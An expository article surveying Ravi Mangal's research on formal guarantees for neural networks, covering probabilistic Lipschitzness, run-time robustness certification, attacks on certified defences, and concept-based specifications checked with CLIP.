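# Ravi Mangal's views on formal guarantees and specifications for AI systems

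## From verifying programs to verifying neural networks, up to 2020

Ravi Mangal is a computer scientist at Colorado State University. He applies formal methods, the mathematical analysis of what programs can and cannot do, to machine learning. Much of his research concerns how much one can prove about a neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from numerical weights fitted to examples.

Mangal came to the subject from research on ordinary software. According to his curriculum vitae, he was a graduate researcher at Georgia Tech from 2012 to 2020 and took his doctorate there under Alessandro Orso. His papers from 2014 to 2016 are about program analysis, which uses algorithms to work out properties of code from its text. Two of them won distinguished paper awards. From January 2021 to June 2024 he was a postdoctoral researcher with Corina Păsăreanu at Carnegie Mellon University, and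 he joined Colorado State in August 2024. In the acknowledgements of his dissertation, *Reasoning About Programs in Statistically Modeled First-Order Environments* (2020), Mangal credits Aditya Nori of Microsoft Research with introducing him to the use of statistics in program verification, and traces his work on neural networks to their discussions.

Most of the sources for Mangal's views are co-authored papers, whose claims belong to the whole team. He is the sole author of his dissertation and an undated research statement. The dissertation's chapter on neural networks largely repeats a joint paper, so the statement is the fullest account of his views that he wrote alone. It dates from between November 2023 and June 2024, because he cites a preprint from that November and describes himself as a postdoctoral researcher at Carnegie Mellon. He also describes what he would do as a faculty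 member, so the statement is partly a case for hiring him.

### Specifications, and why networks lack them

A specification is a precise statement of what a program must or must not do. For a sorting program, it might be that the output contains the same items as the input, in ascending order. Formal verification means proving mathematically that the program meets its specification on every input in a stated set, whereas testing covers only the inputs that somebody tried.

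A checker is sound if whatever it certifies is true. A sound checker may still fail to certify things that are true, and some of these failures are hard to avoid for neural networks. *Lipschitz Thinking*, a review of robust networks discussed below, cites a proof that complete verification is NP-complete for networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through and turn negative ones into zero. All known methods for such problems take exponential time in the worst case. Practical tools therefore approximate, and to stay sound they must err on the side of not certifying.

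All of this assumes that a specification exists. In the two-page position paper *Checking Probabilistic Properties of Neural Networks via Symbolic Methods and Sampling* (2019), Mangal, Nori and Orso observed that networks are "used exactly when such logical correctness specifications are unavailable". People train a network to recognise images because nobody knows how to write down what makes something a picture of a cat. If they could, they might have written the program by hand. Instead they have a set of examples, and they can directly check only whether the network agrees with those.

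Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, called specification an even harder task for networks than for traditional programs, which implies that it is hard for both. They also held that partial specifications remain possible. For example, one can require an image classifier to treat nearly identical images alike, or not to leak private training data, even though nobody can state everything it should do.

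Mangal's later *Research Statement* repeats this diagnosis and adds that deep networks are brittle and opaque. He calls them brittle because slight differences between the conditions of training and use can badly degrade their performance, and opaque because their structure and parameters do not reveal the logic by which they reach an answer. Opacity later led him to look for human concepts inside networks, but his work up to 2020 was about brittleness.

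### Local robustness

The usual way to make brittleness precise is local robustness. A network f is locally robust at an input x, within a radius r, if

for all x′: ‖x − x′‖ ≤ r implies f(x′) = f(x).

The double bars stand for a chosen measure of distance. For images it might be the largest change in any pixel.

An illustrative classifier takes two numbers, a and b, computes the score 2a − b, and outputs "yes" if the score is positive and "no" otherwise. At the input (0.5, 0.4), the score is 0.6. If each number can change by at most 0.1, the score can drop by at most 0.3 and the output remains "yes", so the classifier is locally robust at that input for r = 0.1. It is not locally robust there for r = 0.25, because the input can then change to (0.25, 0.65), where the score is −0.15 and the output is "no".

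In their 2019 paper, Mangal and colleagues objected that this property is both too strong and too weak. Outside security settings it is too strong, because it requires the same answer on every nearby input, including ones that would almost never occur. It is too weak because it covers only the inputs at which someone has proved it, and there is no principled way to choose those inputs. In the example, the proof at (0.5, 0.4) does not cover (0.5, 0.95), where the score is 0.05 and a shift of 0.1 flips the answer.

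The obvious fix is global robustness, which requires local robustness at every input. Mangal and colleagues judged that most real networks would violate it. Any classifier whose inputs can vary continuously violates it unless it always gives the same answer. If it gives more than one answer, there is a boundary between them, and two inputs on opposite sides of that boundary can be arbitrarily close together.

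A less strict global property limits how fast the output can change. A function is k-Lipschitz if the distance between two outputs is never more than k times the distance between the inputs. The score 2a − b is 3-Lipschitz if distance is the larger of the changes in a and b. Such a bound also gives local certificates. At (0.5, 0.4) the score is 0.6, and dividing by 3 gives 0.2, so the answer is guaranteed to stay the same within any radius below 0.2.

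In *Probabilistic Lipschitz Analysis of Neural Networks* (2020), Mangal, Sarangmath and colleagues explained why most researchers had nonetheless stayed with local properties. Tight bounds on k are hard to compute for a whole network, and a trained network is unlikely to have a low k unless training enforces one. They thought training was poorly suited to enforcing a low k, because adding logical constraints to the quantity that training minimises makes gradient-based search ineffective.

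Later work has weakened that last argument. In *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks*, Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin (2025) train networks under a global Lipschitz constraint and report competitive accuracy on image datasets up to ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) reviews ten years of work on networks that are certifiable by design.

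### Probabilistic Lipschitzness

Mangal and colleagues' own answer was to keep the property global and let it fail occasionally. They called it probabilistic robustness in 2019 and probabilistic Lipschitzness in 2020. Let D be the probability distribution from which the network's inputs come. The network f has the property if

Pr over x, x′ ∼ D ( ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ k · ‖x − x′‖ | ‖x − x′‖ ≤ r ) ≥ 1 − ε.

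(The 2019 paper uses δ instead of r.) Under this definition, when two inputs drawn at random from D lie within r of each other, the probability that their outputs are at most k times as far apart as the inputs is at least 1 − ε. With k = 3 and ε = 0.05, the outputs must be at most three times as far apart as the inputs for at least 95% of close pairs. Setting ε to zero and r to infinity gives the ordinary k-Lipschitz property. The output has to be a vector of real numbers, so for a classifier the definition applies to the scores that determine the label.

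The guarantee is global because the random pair can come from anywhere in D. A local certificate for a thousand test images covers the neighbourhoods of those images, while a proof of probabilistic Lipschitzness would also cover images nobody has collected yet, guaranteeing that failures among them are rare.

In the position paper, Mangal and colleagues gave two reasons for accepting rare failures. It may be reasonable to call a network robust if it misbehaves only on very unlikely inputs. Also, because training is a random process, a network can't be expected to behave correctly on every input. In the dissertation, Mangal compared the idea to average-case complexity, which measures an algorithm's average running time instead of its worst.

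A bound on how rare the failing pairs are does not protect against an attacker, who searches for the failing 5% rather than drawing inputs from D. Mangal and colleagues accepted this in 2019 and proposed the property only for non-adversarial settings.

A limit on how quickly a network's score can change also does not guarantee that its label stays the same. The toy classifier is 3-Lipschitz everywhere, but its label still flips near (0.5, 0.95), because even a small change in score can change the label near a decision boundary.

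### The certifying algorithm

The 2019 paper described an algorithm that the team had not finished implementing. The algorithm placed two copies of the network side by side, so that one input to the doubled network stood for a pair of inputs to the original. It then worked backwards from violations of the Lipschitz condition to regions of input pairs that might cause them, and sampled within those regions to estimate the probability of a violation. In the dissertation, Mangal calls this algorithm impractical. The number of regions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, sampling takes a lot of computation, and the algorithm can establish only with high probability that the network is probabilistically robust.

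The 2020 replacement, PROLIP, avoids sampling. It needs a generative model g, a second network that turns random noise into realistic inputs. To produce an input, one draws a vector z from a standard normal distribution and feeds it to g. The output of g then goes into f, the network under study. Mangal and colleagues write this chain as one short program in a small language of their own, which lets them use the standard tools of program analysis. Given a box in the space of z, meaning a range for each coordinate, PROLIP proceeds as follows:

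1. It pushes the box through g with interval arithmetic, computing a lower and an upper limit for each number. The result is a box that contains every input that g can produce from the starting box, and usually many others.
2. It runs f on that second box and tracks limits on each partial derivative of the output with respect to the input. Where the limits do not settle whether a ReLU unit is on or off, it follows both cases and merges them.
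3. It takes the largest absolute value that each derivative could have and computes the norm of the resulting matrix, the most by which the matrix can stretch any vector. This number, k_U, is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of f in the region.
4. It measures the diagonal of the second box, which gives the greatest possible distance d between two inputs there.
5. It computes the probability that two independent draws of z both land in the starting box. For boxes under a normal distribution this is a simple formula, which is why the method uses boxes.

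The authors proved that PROLIP is sound, meaning that a random pair has at least the computed probability of coming from the box and satisfying the Lipschitz condition with constant k_U.

They tested it on three classifiers, one for MNIST (handwritten digits) and a small and a large one for CIFAR-10 (small colour pictures in ten classes). The noise vector z had 100 coordinates. For each classifier they picked five random centres and drew three boxes around each, extending 0.00001, 0.001 or 0.1 to either side in every coordinate. These are the bounds on the Lipschitz constant:

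| Classifier | ±0.00001 | ±0.001 | ±0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10.7 to 17.5 | 115.4 | 115.4 |
| CIFAR-10, small | 181,400 to 325,200 | 421,800 | 421,800 |
| CIFAR-10, large | 5.3 to 6.7 × 10¹⁴ | 8.07 × 10¹⁴ | 8.07 × 10¹⁴ |

The bounds stop growing because, from ±0.001 on, the box that comes out of g already spans the entire input space of f, so PROLIP is bounding the global Lipschitz constant and the generative model no longer helps. A bound of 8 × 10¹⁴ permits practically any behaviour. The authors found their bounds comparable to those of other methods of the time, so the looseness was not peculiar to PROLIP. Running time was also a problem. The large CIFAR-10 classifier required a matrix of 131,072 by 131,072 entries, and handling its convolution layers took far longer than everything else.

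The experiment measured running time and did not prove any of the three classifiers probabilistically Lipschitz. A proof needs an outer procedure that picks boxes, runs PROLIP on each, and adds up the probabilities of those with d ≤ r and k_U ≤ k until the total reaches 1 − ε. The authors only sketched this procedure and left open how to choose the boxes. They acknowledged that the stopping rule is too strict. If only a fifth of random pairs are close, the total cannot pass 0.2 for any network.

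A pair counts only if both draws of z land in the same box. If the space is divided into ten equally likely boxes, each contributes 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so the total cannot exceed 0.1 even for a perfectly smooth network. With boxes that do not overlap, a proof would need a single box that holds at least 1 − ε of all the probability. The boxes in the experiment held far less. A standard normal variable falls within 0.1 of a given value with probability at most 0.08, so the largest box, with 100 coordinates, held no more than about 10⁻¹¹⁰ of the total. Mangal and his coauthors concluded that PROLIP looked feasible as a building block. Its running time on small networks supports that, but they did not show how to get from the building block to a finished proof.

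The definition has had more lasting influence than the algorithm. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025), a guide to the field, presents probabilistic Lipschitzness as a global counterpart of local probabilistic robustness, which measures how likely a small random change to a single input is to alter the output.

### What it assumes about the inputs

The guarantee depends on the input distribution D. In 2019 Mangal and colleagues conceded that the true distribution would usually be unknown, and suggested proving the property for some standard distribution instead, which they thought would still be informative. By 2020 they proposed learning D from data, which they considered reasonable given the rapid progress in generative models. The theorem then holds for the inputs that the generative model g produces. Whether it holds for the inputs the network receives in use depends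 on how closely g matches the real input distribution, which PROLIP cannot check.

Even a perfect g describes only one environment. In the closing chapter of his dissertation, Mangal notes that people may deploy a network in settings similar but not identical to the modelled one, and he proposes, as future work, certifying robustness for a whole family of distributions. Not knowing the distribution later became one of the reasons for checking inputs individually at run time.

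## What a robustness certificate guarantees, 2021 to 2023

In July 2022 Mangal gave a talk, "The Necessity of Run-time Techniques for Safe ML", at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science seminars. His abstract, which covers joint work with six colleagues, appears in *Machine Learning and Logical Reasoning*, the seminar report by Bardin, Jha and Ganesh. He started from a problem that had already arisen in the work on probabilistic Lipschitzness. A network should be locally robust at every in-distribution input, meaning every input of the kind it was trained on and is likely to receive in use. Nobody knows that set in advance, so a developer cannot prove local robustness over all of it before deployment.

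Mangal advocated checking each input as it arrives. A certifier tries to prove that the network is locally robust at that input. If the proof succeeds, the system uses the prediction; otherwise the network abstains and a fallback, typically a person, makes the decision. This run-time check needs no model of the input distribution, but every abstention takes somebody's time, so Mangal also presented a way to avoid some abstentions.

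### Repairing outputs

The method comes from *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification* (2021), by Leino, Fromherz, Mangal and colleagues. The paper's main example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system's networks take five readings, such as the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both, and score five possible pieces of advice: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Abstention is of little use here because an aircraft in flight cannot wait for a person to take over.

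Other researchers had written ten safety properties for these networks and found that the networks violate some of them. According to one property, "clear of conflict" must not get the highest score when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Leino and colleagues call a rule of this form a safe-ordering constraint. It has a precondition on the input, here a set of ranges for the distance, angles and speeds, and a postcondition on the order of the output scores. If y₀ is the score for "clear of conflict", the postcondition is

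y₀ < y₁ or y₀ < y₂ or y₀ < y₃ or y₀ < y₄.

Nine of the ten properties fit this form. The tenth limits the value of a score, not its place in the order.

To enforce the constraints, the team added a final layer to the network. The layer checks which preconditions hold for the current input and whether the scores satisfy the matching postconditions. If they don't, it finds an order that does and changes the scores to match. It abstains only if the constraints contradict each other at that input. The team proved that the output satisfies the constraints on every other input, and that the layer keeps the network's top prediction whenever some permitted order puts it first. A repair can therefore make a correct answer wrong only if the specification forbids that answer.

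The repair added 0.26 to 0.82 milliseconds on three benchmarks. The delay depends on the constraints and the number of classes, so a larger network does not make it longer. Solving ordering constraints is NP-complete in general, though Mangal and his coauthors expect hard cases to be rare in practice.

Mangal acknowledged in the talk that local robustness does not fit into this scheme. A safe-ordering constraint concerns the output at one input, whereas local robustness compares that output with the outputs at all neighbouring inputs. He left repairing failed robustness checks to future research. The scheme also requires somebody to write a precondition that a computer can evaluate. A few inequalities are enough for five sensor readings, but nobody has a formula over the pixels of a camera image for "an aircraft is straight ahead".

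### Forcing a network to abstain

Abstention therefore remained the only response to a failed robustness check, and an attacker can make a model abstain. *Degradation Attacks on Certifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), on which Mangal shared first authorship, showed that any defence of this kind is over-cautious.

The toy classifier from the previous section, which outputs "yes" when 2a − b is positive, shows why. At (0.5, 0.5) the score is 0.5, and changes of up to 0.1 in each number can lower it only to 0.2, so a check with radius 0.1 passes. If an attacker shifts the input to (0.4, 0.6), the score is 0.2 and the answer is still "yes", which is correct. But the check then covers the neighbourhood of the shifted input, including (0.3, 0.7), where the score is −0.1, so the check fails and the classifier abstains. A more precise certifier would not help, because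 the classifier isn't locally robust at (0.4, 0.6).

Leino and colleagues confirmed the effect in experiments on leading certified defences. An independent team raised the same concern in *Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks* (2023), noting that a fallback may need a human operator or may give no prediction. An attacker who cannot change a network's answers can therefore still make it useless or overload its human operators.

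### False certificates from ensembles

The second finding was more serious because it concerned false certificates. In *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers*, Mangal, Wang and colleagues (2022) examined a popular way of combining several networks, each with its own sound certifier. The ensemble tries the networks in a fixed order and returns the first prediction that its network can certify, using that network's certificate as the certificate for the whole ensemble.

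Suppose that at some image the first network has no certificate, while the second answers "cat" with a certificate, which guarantees that it will answer "cat" on all nearby images. The ensemble then gives the second network's answer and certificate. On one of those nearby images, however, the first network may answer "dog" with a certificate, and the ensemble will then answer "dog". The ensemble's certificate for "cat" was therefore false, so the rule for combining the networks is unsound even though both certifiers are sound.

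To see how much this matters in practice, the team attacked ensembles that other researchers had trained and published. The table gives four of the fifteen cases. In the second column, ℓ∞ is the largest change in any pixel value and ℓ₂ is the straight-line distance between two images.

| Data and network | Radius | Best single network: certified robust accuracy | Ensemble: claimed certified robust accuracy | Certificates shown to be false | Ensemble: correct despite the attack |
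|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small (exact training) | ℓ∞, 0.1 | 95.5% | 96.3% | 88.7% | 11.2% |
| MNIST, small | ℓ∞, 0.3 | 56.2% | 65.4% | 88.9% | 7.7% |
| CIFAR-10, small | ℓ∞, 2/255 | 46.4% | 56.7% | 11.5% | 50.1% |
| CIFAR-10, large | ℓ₂, 36/255 | 50.3% | 58.7% | 2.7% | 57.2% |

The team found false certificates in all fifteen cases, so the published certified accuracies of such ensembles are invalid. They also claim that an ensemble's accuracy under attack is "almost always" worse than the certified accuracy of its best member, but they showed this in only seven cases, all on MNIST. In the other eight, the ensemble might still be worse, since a different attack could succeed where theirs failed.

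Mangal and colleagues also designed a sound alternative based on voting. The ensemble gets a certificate only if the certified votes for the winning label outnumber all the uncertified votes plus the certified votes for any rival. Only the uncertified networks can change their answers on nearby inputs, and the winner would stay ahead even if they all switched to the strongest rival. In a thought experiment, three networks that each have a certified robust accuracy of 50% reach 75% by voting, because the inputs on which they succeed overlap in the right way. The team found such gains hard to obtain on realistic data.

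Running several certifiers in sequence is safe if they all examine the same network. Any one sound certificate is then enough, because no other network can supply the prediction. In his research statement, Mangal describes a run-time check of this kind, from a 2022 paper with Păsăreanu, that combines certifiers of differing precision to save time. *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (Maleki, Sadig and colleagues, 2026) uses a related scheme, in which slower certifiers handle only the rival classes that faster ones could not rule out. On a small MNIST network, this cut the average time by up to 86% and certified as many images as the paper's most precise method.

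### Are small perturbations the right target?

By 2023 the field had produced thousands of papers, yet few practitioners had adopted certified defences. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, argued that the research should go on. (The symbol ℓp stands for the family of distances that includes ℓ₂ and ℓ∞.)

They took up an objection to the standard model of an attacker, who may change an input in any way that keeps it within a distance ε of the original. Critics consider this attacker both too weak, because real attackers aren't bound by that limit and can rotate a picture or put a sticker on a road sign, and too strong, because few real attackers control every pixel.

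Mangal and colleagues replied to the complaint that the guarantee is weak by arguing that resistance to small changes is a minimal requirement for security-critical uses. The methods also work for some larger changes. Rotating an image moves it far away in ℓp distance, but researchers can describe the rotation by an angle and certify the network for all angles within a limit.

Mangal and his co-authors also doubted that a more ambitious definition is possible. Ideally, a network would treat two images alike whenever they mean the same thing to a person. The co-authors held that nobody can specify this general notion of semantic similarity in a form that a certifier could use. A second network could judge similarity, but an attacker might fool both networks at once, and the guarantee would depend on a network whose workings are opaque. This argument is plausible but is not a proof, and they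 introduce it with "arguably". It also leaves room for partial definitions, such as the one for rotations.

They did not directly answer the complaint about excessive strength. A guarantee against an attacker who controls every pixel also covers weaker attackers, but it may make the model less accurate or make it abstain in order to prevent attacks that nobody could carry out. The paper's most relevant argument does not depend on attackers. They call a model conceptually sound if it relies on features that people would accept as reasons. A model that recognises dogs by the tennis balls next to them is not conceptually sound, and neither is one whose answer changes because of a meaningless pattern of noise, even if no attacker ever produces that pattern. This argument also bears on Mangal's 2019 objection that local robustness is too strong outside security settings, because it implies that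 failures on very unlikely inputs still matter as signs that a model is not conceptually sound.

### From one input to the whole model

Mangal and his co-authors attributed part of the confusion about certified defences to people using "certification" for three different things. Certified training rewards a network for being easy to certify. In evaluation, developers run a certifier on held-out test data to measure certified robust accuracy. At inference, a certifier checks each input in use, as Mangal had advocated at Dagstuhl. The group thought certification most useful when it begins in training. Certifying an ordinary network afterwards is slow. The best tools they cited could take up to five minutes per input and still settled only about 80% of cases on a small network.

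A robustness certificate covers the area around a single input. Mangal and colleagues thought the field had never stated precisely what such certificates imply about the model as a whole, and they proved one theorem for evaluation and another for inference.

The theorem for evaluation concerns a network F, a distribution D of unaltered inputs, and any distribution D′ that an attacker can produce by moving each input by at most ε. It states that

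certified robust accuracy of F on D ≤ accuracy of F on D′.

If the network is correct and certified on 78% of inputs, its accuracy under attack is at least 78%, whichever attack the adversary chooses, including attacks not yet invented. Testing against known attacks gives no such lower bound. On that 78% of inputs, the network's answer is correct and stays the same anywhere within ε, so it remains correct wherever the attacker moves the input within that distance, provided the true label stays the same too. The theorem therefore assumes that the true label doesn't change within ε and that inputs with different true labels lie at least 2ε apart.

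In practice, developers measure certified robust accuracy on a sample. To bound the difference between the measured and true figures, the paper cites Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error. With 10,000 independently drawn test images, the true figure is at most about 1.2 percentage points below the measured one, with 95% confidence. Unlike probabilistic Lipschitzness, this guarantee covers attackers. It still depends on D, so it no longer holds if the network is deployed in an environment where unaltered inputs look different from the test data.

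The theorem for inference requires no assumption about D. If a network with a run-time check gives an answer at all, the input is not an adversarial example, meaning that the network would have given the same answer to the unaltered original. That answer can still be wrong, so a network can classify a cat as a dog with a valid certificate.

The two theorems together also do not ensure that a network with a run-time check will keep answering under attack. The first theorem counts the answers of the plain network, which never abstains. An image that passes the check at radius ε may fail after an attacker moves it, as in the toy example. To rule that out, the network must give the same answer everywhere within 2ε of the original image, because the attacker can move the image by up to ε and the check covers a further ε around the moved image. Even then, an imprecise certifier might fail to find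 the proof.

### Accuracy, robustness and ease of certification

Mangal and colleagues disputed the view, held by many researchers, that robustness inevitably makes a network less accurate and that requiring certificates lowers accuracy further. An influential argument for this trade-off uses data in which inputs with different labels can be arbitrarily close together, so no classifier can be both accurate and robust. But a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists if inputs with different labels are at least 2ε apart, which Mangal and colleagues say is true of standard datasets.

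They also relied on Leino's 2023 result that there is always such a classifier that is also easy to certify. For this classifier, the distance from an input to the decision boundary is exactly Δ/K, where Δ is the lead of the top score over the next and K is the Lipschitz constant. The toy classifier has the same property. At (0.5, 0.4), its answer changes at a distance of 0.2, exactly where the Lipschitz guarantee ends. For most networks, Δ/K is smaller than the true distance, so the check rejects some inputs that are robust. The advantage of the check is that it is fast, because developers can compute K once, before deployment.

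The authors conceded that although such a classifier exists, training might not find it, and that it may need a larger network than robustness alone would. They still concluded that training networks to have a small, easily computed Lipschitz constant may be the most promising approach. Mangal had changed his mind, since in 2020 he and other co-authors had thought training poorly suited to enforcing such a constant. By 2023 there was evidence for the new view. Certified robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 had grown by more than half within a few years, and Lipschitz methods had produced the best results. Several of the authors had helped to develop those methods, so they were not neutral judges.

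### Faults in the certifiers themselves

Both theorems assume that the certifier is sound. An early and influential Lipschitz-based certifier came from Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*. All three are co-authors of the 2023 position paper, though Mangal did not work on the certifier. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found three faults in its code that an attacker could exploit:

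- An error in computing the Lipschitz constant could make it far too small. For one manipulated MNIST network, the code reported a certified robust accuracy of 98.42%, yet Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples for 8,682 of the 10,000 test images.
- The code certified any output whose scores were all equal.
- Rounding could reduce the computed constant to zero.

The design also had a weakness, because it estimated the constant with a method that approaches the true value from below, and a sound certifier needs an upper bound. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) had already used rounding errors to find adversarial examples inside certified radii, with success rates of over 50% on random linear classifiers and 15% on an MNIST network in the easier of its two settings.

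Tobler and colleagues responded by writing a new, formally verified certifier in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. It uses exact fractions and a method that approaches the constant from above. On an MNIST network at radius 0.3, it certified 95.74% of test images, compared with 95.76% for the old code, so the faults hardly affected the result on a network that nobody had tampered with. They matter when an attacker supplies the network or the inputs, which is the situation certificates are meant for.

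The new certifier handles only simple networks. On CIFAR-10 at an ℓ₂ radius of 0.141, it gave a certified robust accuracy of 35.95%. Tobler and colleagues put the best result from unverified certifiers at 78.1%, for networks whose ordinary accuracy is about ten points higher. That ten-point gap is small enough to support the 2023 argument that a network can be both accurate and certifiably robust, but the radius is very small. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, each with 256 possible levels. A change of 0.141 spread evenly over the image moves each number by about two thirds of one level.

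Research on training continues. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, by Lai, Huang and colleagues, proposes a more expressive layer for Lipschitz networks. But progress is hard to measure. *CTBench*, by Mao, Balauca and Vechev, found that researchers often compare training methods under different conditions and with poorly tuned settings.

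### Language models

In his research statement, written in the months after the position paper, Mangal is less optimistic about training. He writes that the problem of learning classifiers with high certified robust accuracy "remains unsolved even after intensive efforts", and that large language models have made it worse. These models are sensitive to small changes in their input, they make up information, and users can prompt them to break their safety rules. Mangal still thinks it is important to fix these weaknesses in training, but notes that progress has been slow and that organisations deploy vulnerable models in the meantime.

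Mangal therefore sees run-time mechanisms as a promising way to protect existing models. Such a mechanism would examine a language model's input, output and internal state to decide whether the model should abstain. Mangal does not claim that these decisions would come with proofs. The fast Lipschitz check is not available for standard language models because the attention layers in these models have no Lipschitz bound, as Mangal and colleagues pointed out in 2023.

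## Specifications written in human concepts, 2023 to 2025

Users of an image classifier usually want more than local robustness. They might, for example, want it to recognise trucks by their wheels rather than by the road behind them. But describing wheels in pixels is as hard as describing an aircraft straight ahead.

From 2023 on, Mangal and his co-authors looked inside the network for better terms in which to write specifications. Mangal writes in his research statement that the early layers of a typical network extract concepts from the input, and later layers use those concepts to make decisions. A concept is a feature that people can name, such as "wheels" or "metallic". If researchers can find out how a network represents wheels, they can write a requirement about wheels and check it on the later layers.

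### Rules over neurons

In 2023 Mangal and five colleagues proposed feature-guided analysis. People first label a small set of images by whether they contain a feature, such as a shadow. The method then records the neuron values in one layer for each image and fits a decision tree that separates images with the feature from those without it. Each path through the tree gives a rule. *Ensembles-based Feature Guided Analysis* (2026), which extends the method, gives an example from a network for handwritten digits: if neuron 31 in layer 1 is at most 4.32 and neuron 45 is at most 1.94, the feature is present. *Feature-Guided Analysis of Neural Networks* (2025) is a replication study of the method.

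Mangal and his colleagues tried the method on TaxiNet, a network that estimates an aircraft's position relative to a runway's centre line. They labelled 450 images for ten features and used half of the images to learn rules. The network made larger errors when the centre line was missing, so they suggested using the centre-line rules as a run-time check that rejects such images.

A second test, on an object detector for street scenes, checked whether the rules held on new images. The team kept only rules with no exceptions among the 2,000 images used for learning. On 2,000 new images, 69% to 74% of those that satisfied a rule had the feature. A verifier could prove that a network behaves well whenever a rule's condition holds, but the proof would not show that the condition picks out the right images. The team left such proofs to future work.

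### The Con_spec language

Labelling images for every feature takes a lot of work. Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024) avoided this labelling in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* by using CLIP, a vision-language model that places images and text in one shared embedding space. An embedding is the vector of numbers a network uses internally to represent an input.

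They also defined a specification language, Con_spec, with two basic statements. The statement predict(x, c) means that the classifier assigns image x to class c. The strength predicate, written con₁ > con₂, means that the first concept is more strongly present in the image than the second. Users combine these statements with "and", "or" and "not". For example,

predict(truck) ⇒ wheels > ears

requires that whenever the model predicts "truck", wheels are more strongly present than ears. An image violates the specification if the model calls it a truck although ears are at least as strong as wheels. The authors regard such specifications as formal explanations, which test whether the model predicts "truck" for the right reasons. Specifications can also run from concepts to classes: if an image has wheels and is metallic but has no ears, the model must answer "truck" or "car".

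Whether a specification is true depends on the classifier, a set B of inputs, and a concept representation map, which is a function that gives the strength of each concept in an input. Con_spec does not specify this map, so it does not define "wheels" on its own.

### From captions to linear constraints

CLIP supplies the definition. Its developers trained it on images with captions so that the embeddings of an image and its caption point in similar directions. Mangal and colleagues used this as follows:

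1. They wrote many captions for each concept, such as "a photo containing a metallic object", and averaged CLIP's embeddings of them. The average gives the direction that stands for the concept.
2. They learned an affine map, r(w) = Mw + d, from the classifier's embeddings to CLIP's. The matrix M and the vector d minimise the average squared distance between the mapped embedding of a training image and CLIP's own embedding of the same image. Earlier work by other researchers had found that such simple maps work well.
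3. They defined the strength of a concept in an image as the cosine of the angle between the image's mapped embedding and the concept's direction.

Nobody has to label images for concepts, and the verifier does not have to analyse CLIP's image encoder or most of the classifier. A classifier consists of an encoder, which turns pixels into an embedding, and a head, which turns the embedding into a class. The authors proved that the classifier satisfies a specification on the inputs in B exactly when the head satisfies it on their embeddings, so the verifier only has to analyse the head. In their case study, the head was a single linear layer.

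The remaining problem is linear. "The model predicts truck" means that the truck score is at least as high as each of the other scores, which gives one linear inequality per rival class. Cosine is not linear, because it divides by the length of the mapped embedding z. But both sides of a comparison divide by the same length, which therefore cancels. If q₁ and q₂ are the directions for wheels and ears, scaled to length one, "wheels > ears" becomes

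z · q₁ > z · q₂.

A solver then searches the chosen region for an embedding that the head classifies as a truck but that violates this inequality. If there is none, the specification is proved. Each search took at most a few seconds.

### The case study

The team tested the method on RIVAL10, a set of about 26,000 photographs in ten classes, with labels for 18 attributes such as "wheels", "hairy" and "long". They counted an attribute as relevant to a class if more than 70% of the class's training images had it, and expected every relevant attribute to be stronger than every irrelevant one. Trucks have six relevant attributes and twelve irrelevant ones, which gives 72 predicates. The total for all classes was 522. (The method itself does not need these labels, because an expert could list the relevant concepts.)

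The classifier was ResNet18, a standard image network, with an accuracy of 96.73%. CLIP reached 98.79% on the same task without being trained on it. The affine map had an R² of 0.786 on test images, so it accounted for about 79% of the variation in CLIP's embeddings. The predicates for trucks and cars, except those involving "text", held for most test images of those classes. The team took this as evidence that the concept map was good.

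For the proofs, they kept only predicates that held on more than 95% of training images. Lacking an exact definition of the in-distribution inputs, they tried three kinds of region in the space of embeddings:

- the smallest box around the embeddings of all images that the model assigned to the class
- the smallest box around those it assigned correctly
- several smaller boxes, each around a group of images with a similar pattern of neuron values (11 boxes for trucks and 10 for cars).

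The solver also measured how badly each specification could fail. Violations were smaller in the second kind of region than in the first, and overall smaller still in the third, where different boxes satisfied different specifications. Only three boxes, two for trucks and one for cars, satisfied every specification, and each contained a single embedding. The team also checked CLIP itself as a classifier, using boxes around the average embedding of each class, and found counterexamples in every case. They concluded that the properties, much like local robustness, hold "only in small regions".

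Some of the failures may come from the boxes. Suppose an embedding has only two numbers, the strength of wheels and the strength of ears, and two truck images lie at (0.5, 0.1) and (0.9, 0.6). Wheels are stronger in both. But the smallest box around them also contains (0.5, 0.6), where ears are stronger, so the proof fails even if no photograph has that embedding. ResNet18's embeddings have 512 numbers, which allows far more combinations that no image produces. Mangal and his coauthors found that violations were often due to such noise, and they described finding a better definition of B as an important open challenge.

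### What a proof means here

A successful proof covers every embedding in its box, including those of images nobody has collected, but not a new truck image whose embedding falls outside the box. It also does not show that the prediction is correct. *Lipschitz Thinking* points out that certifying correctness would require the true label at the time of use, and that no current method comes close to this. The proof also does not show that the model used the wheels to reach its answer, only that "truck" and the stronger signal for wheels occur together throughout the box.

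In the proof, "wheels" means a direction in CLIP's embedding space, and a learned map carries ResNet18's embeddings into that space. The team calls the two spaces faithfully aligned if the map takes every image's ResNet18 embedding exactly to CLIP's embedding of that image, but their own counterexamples show that it does not. ResNet18 classified one photograph of a plane as a ship. CLIP classified the photograph correctly, but when the team gave CLIP's classification head the mapped ResNet18 embedding, it also answered "ship". A proof about mapped embeddings therefore may not hold for the concepts CLIP would detect from the image itself.

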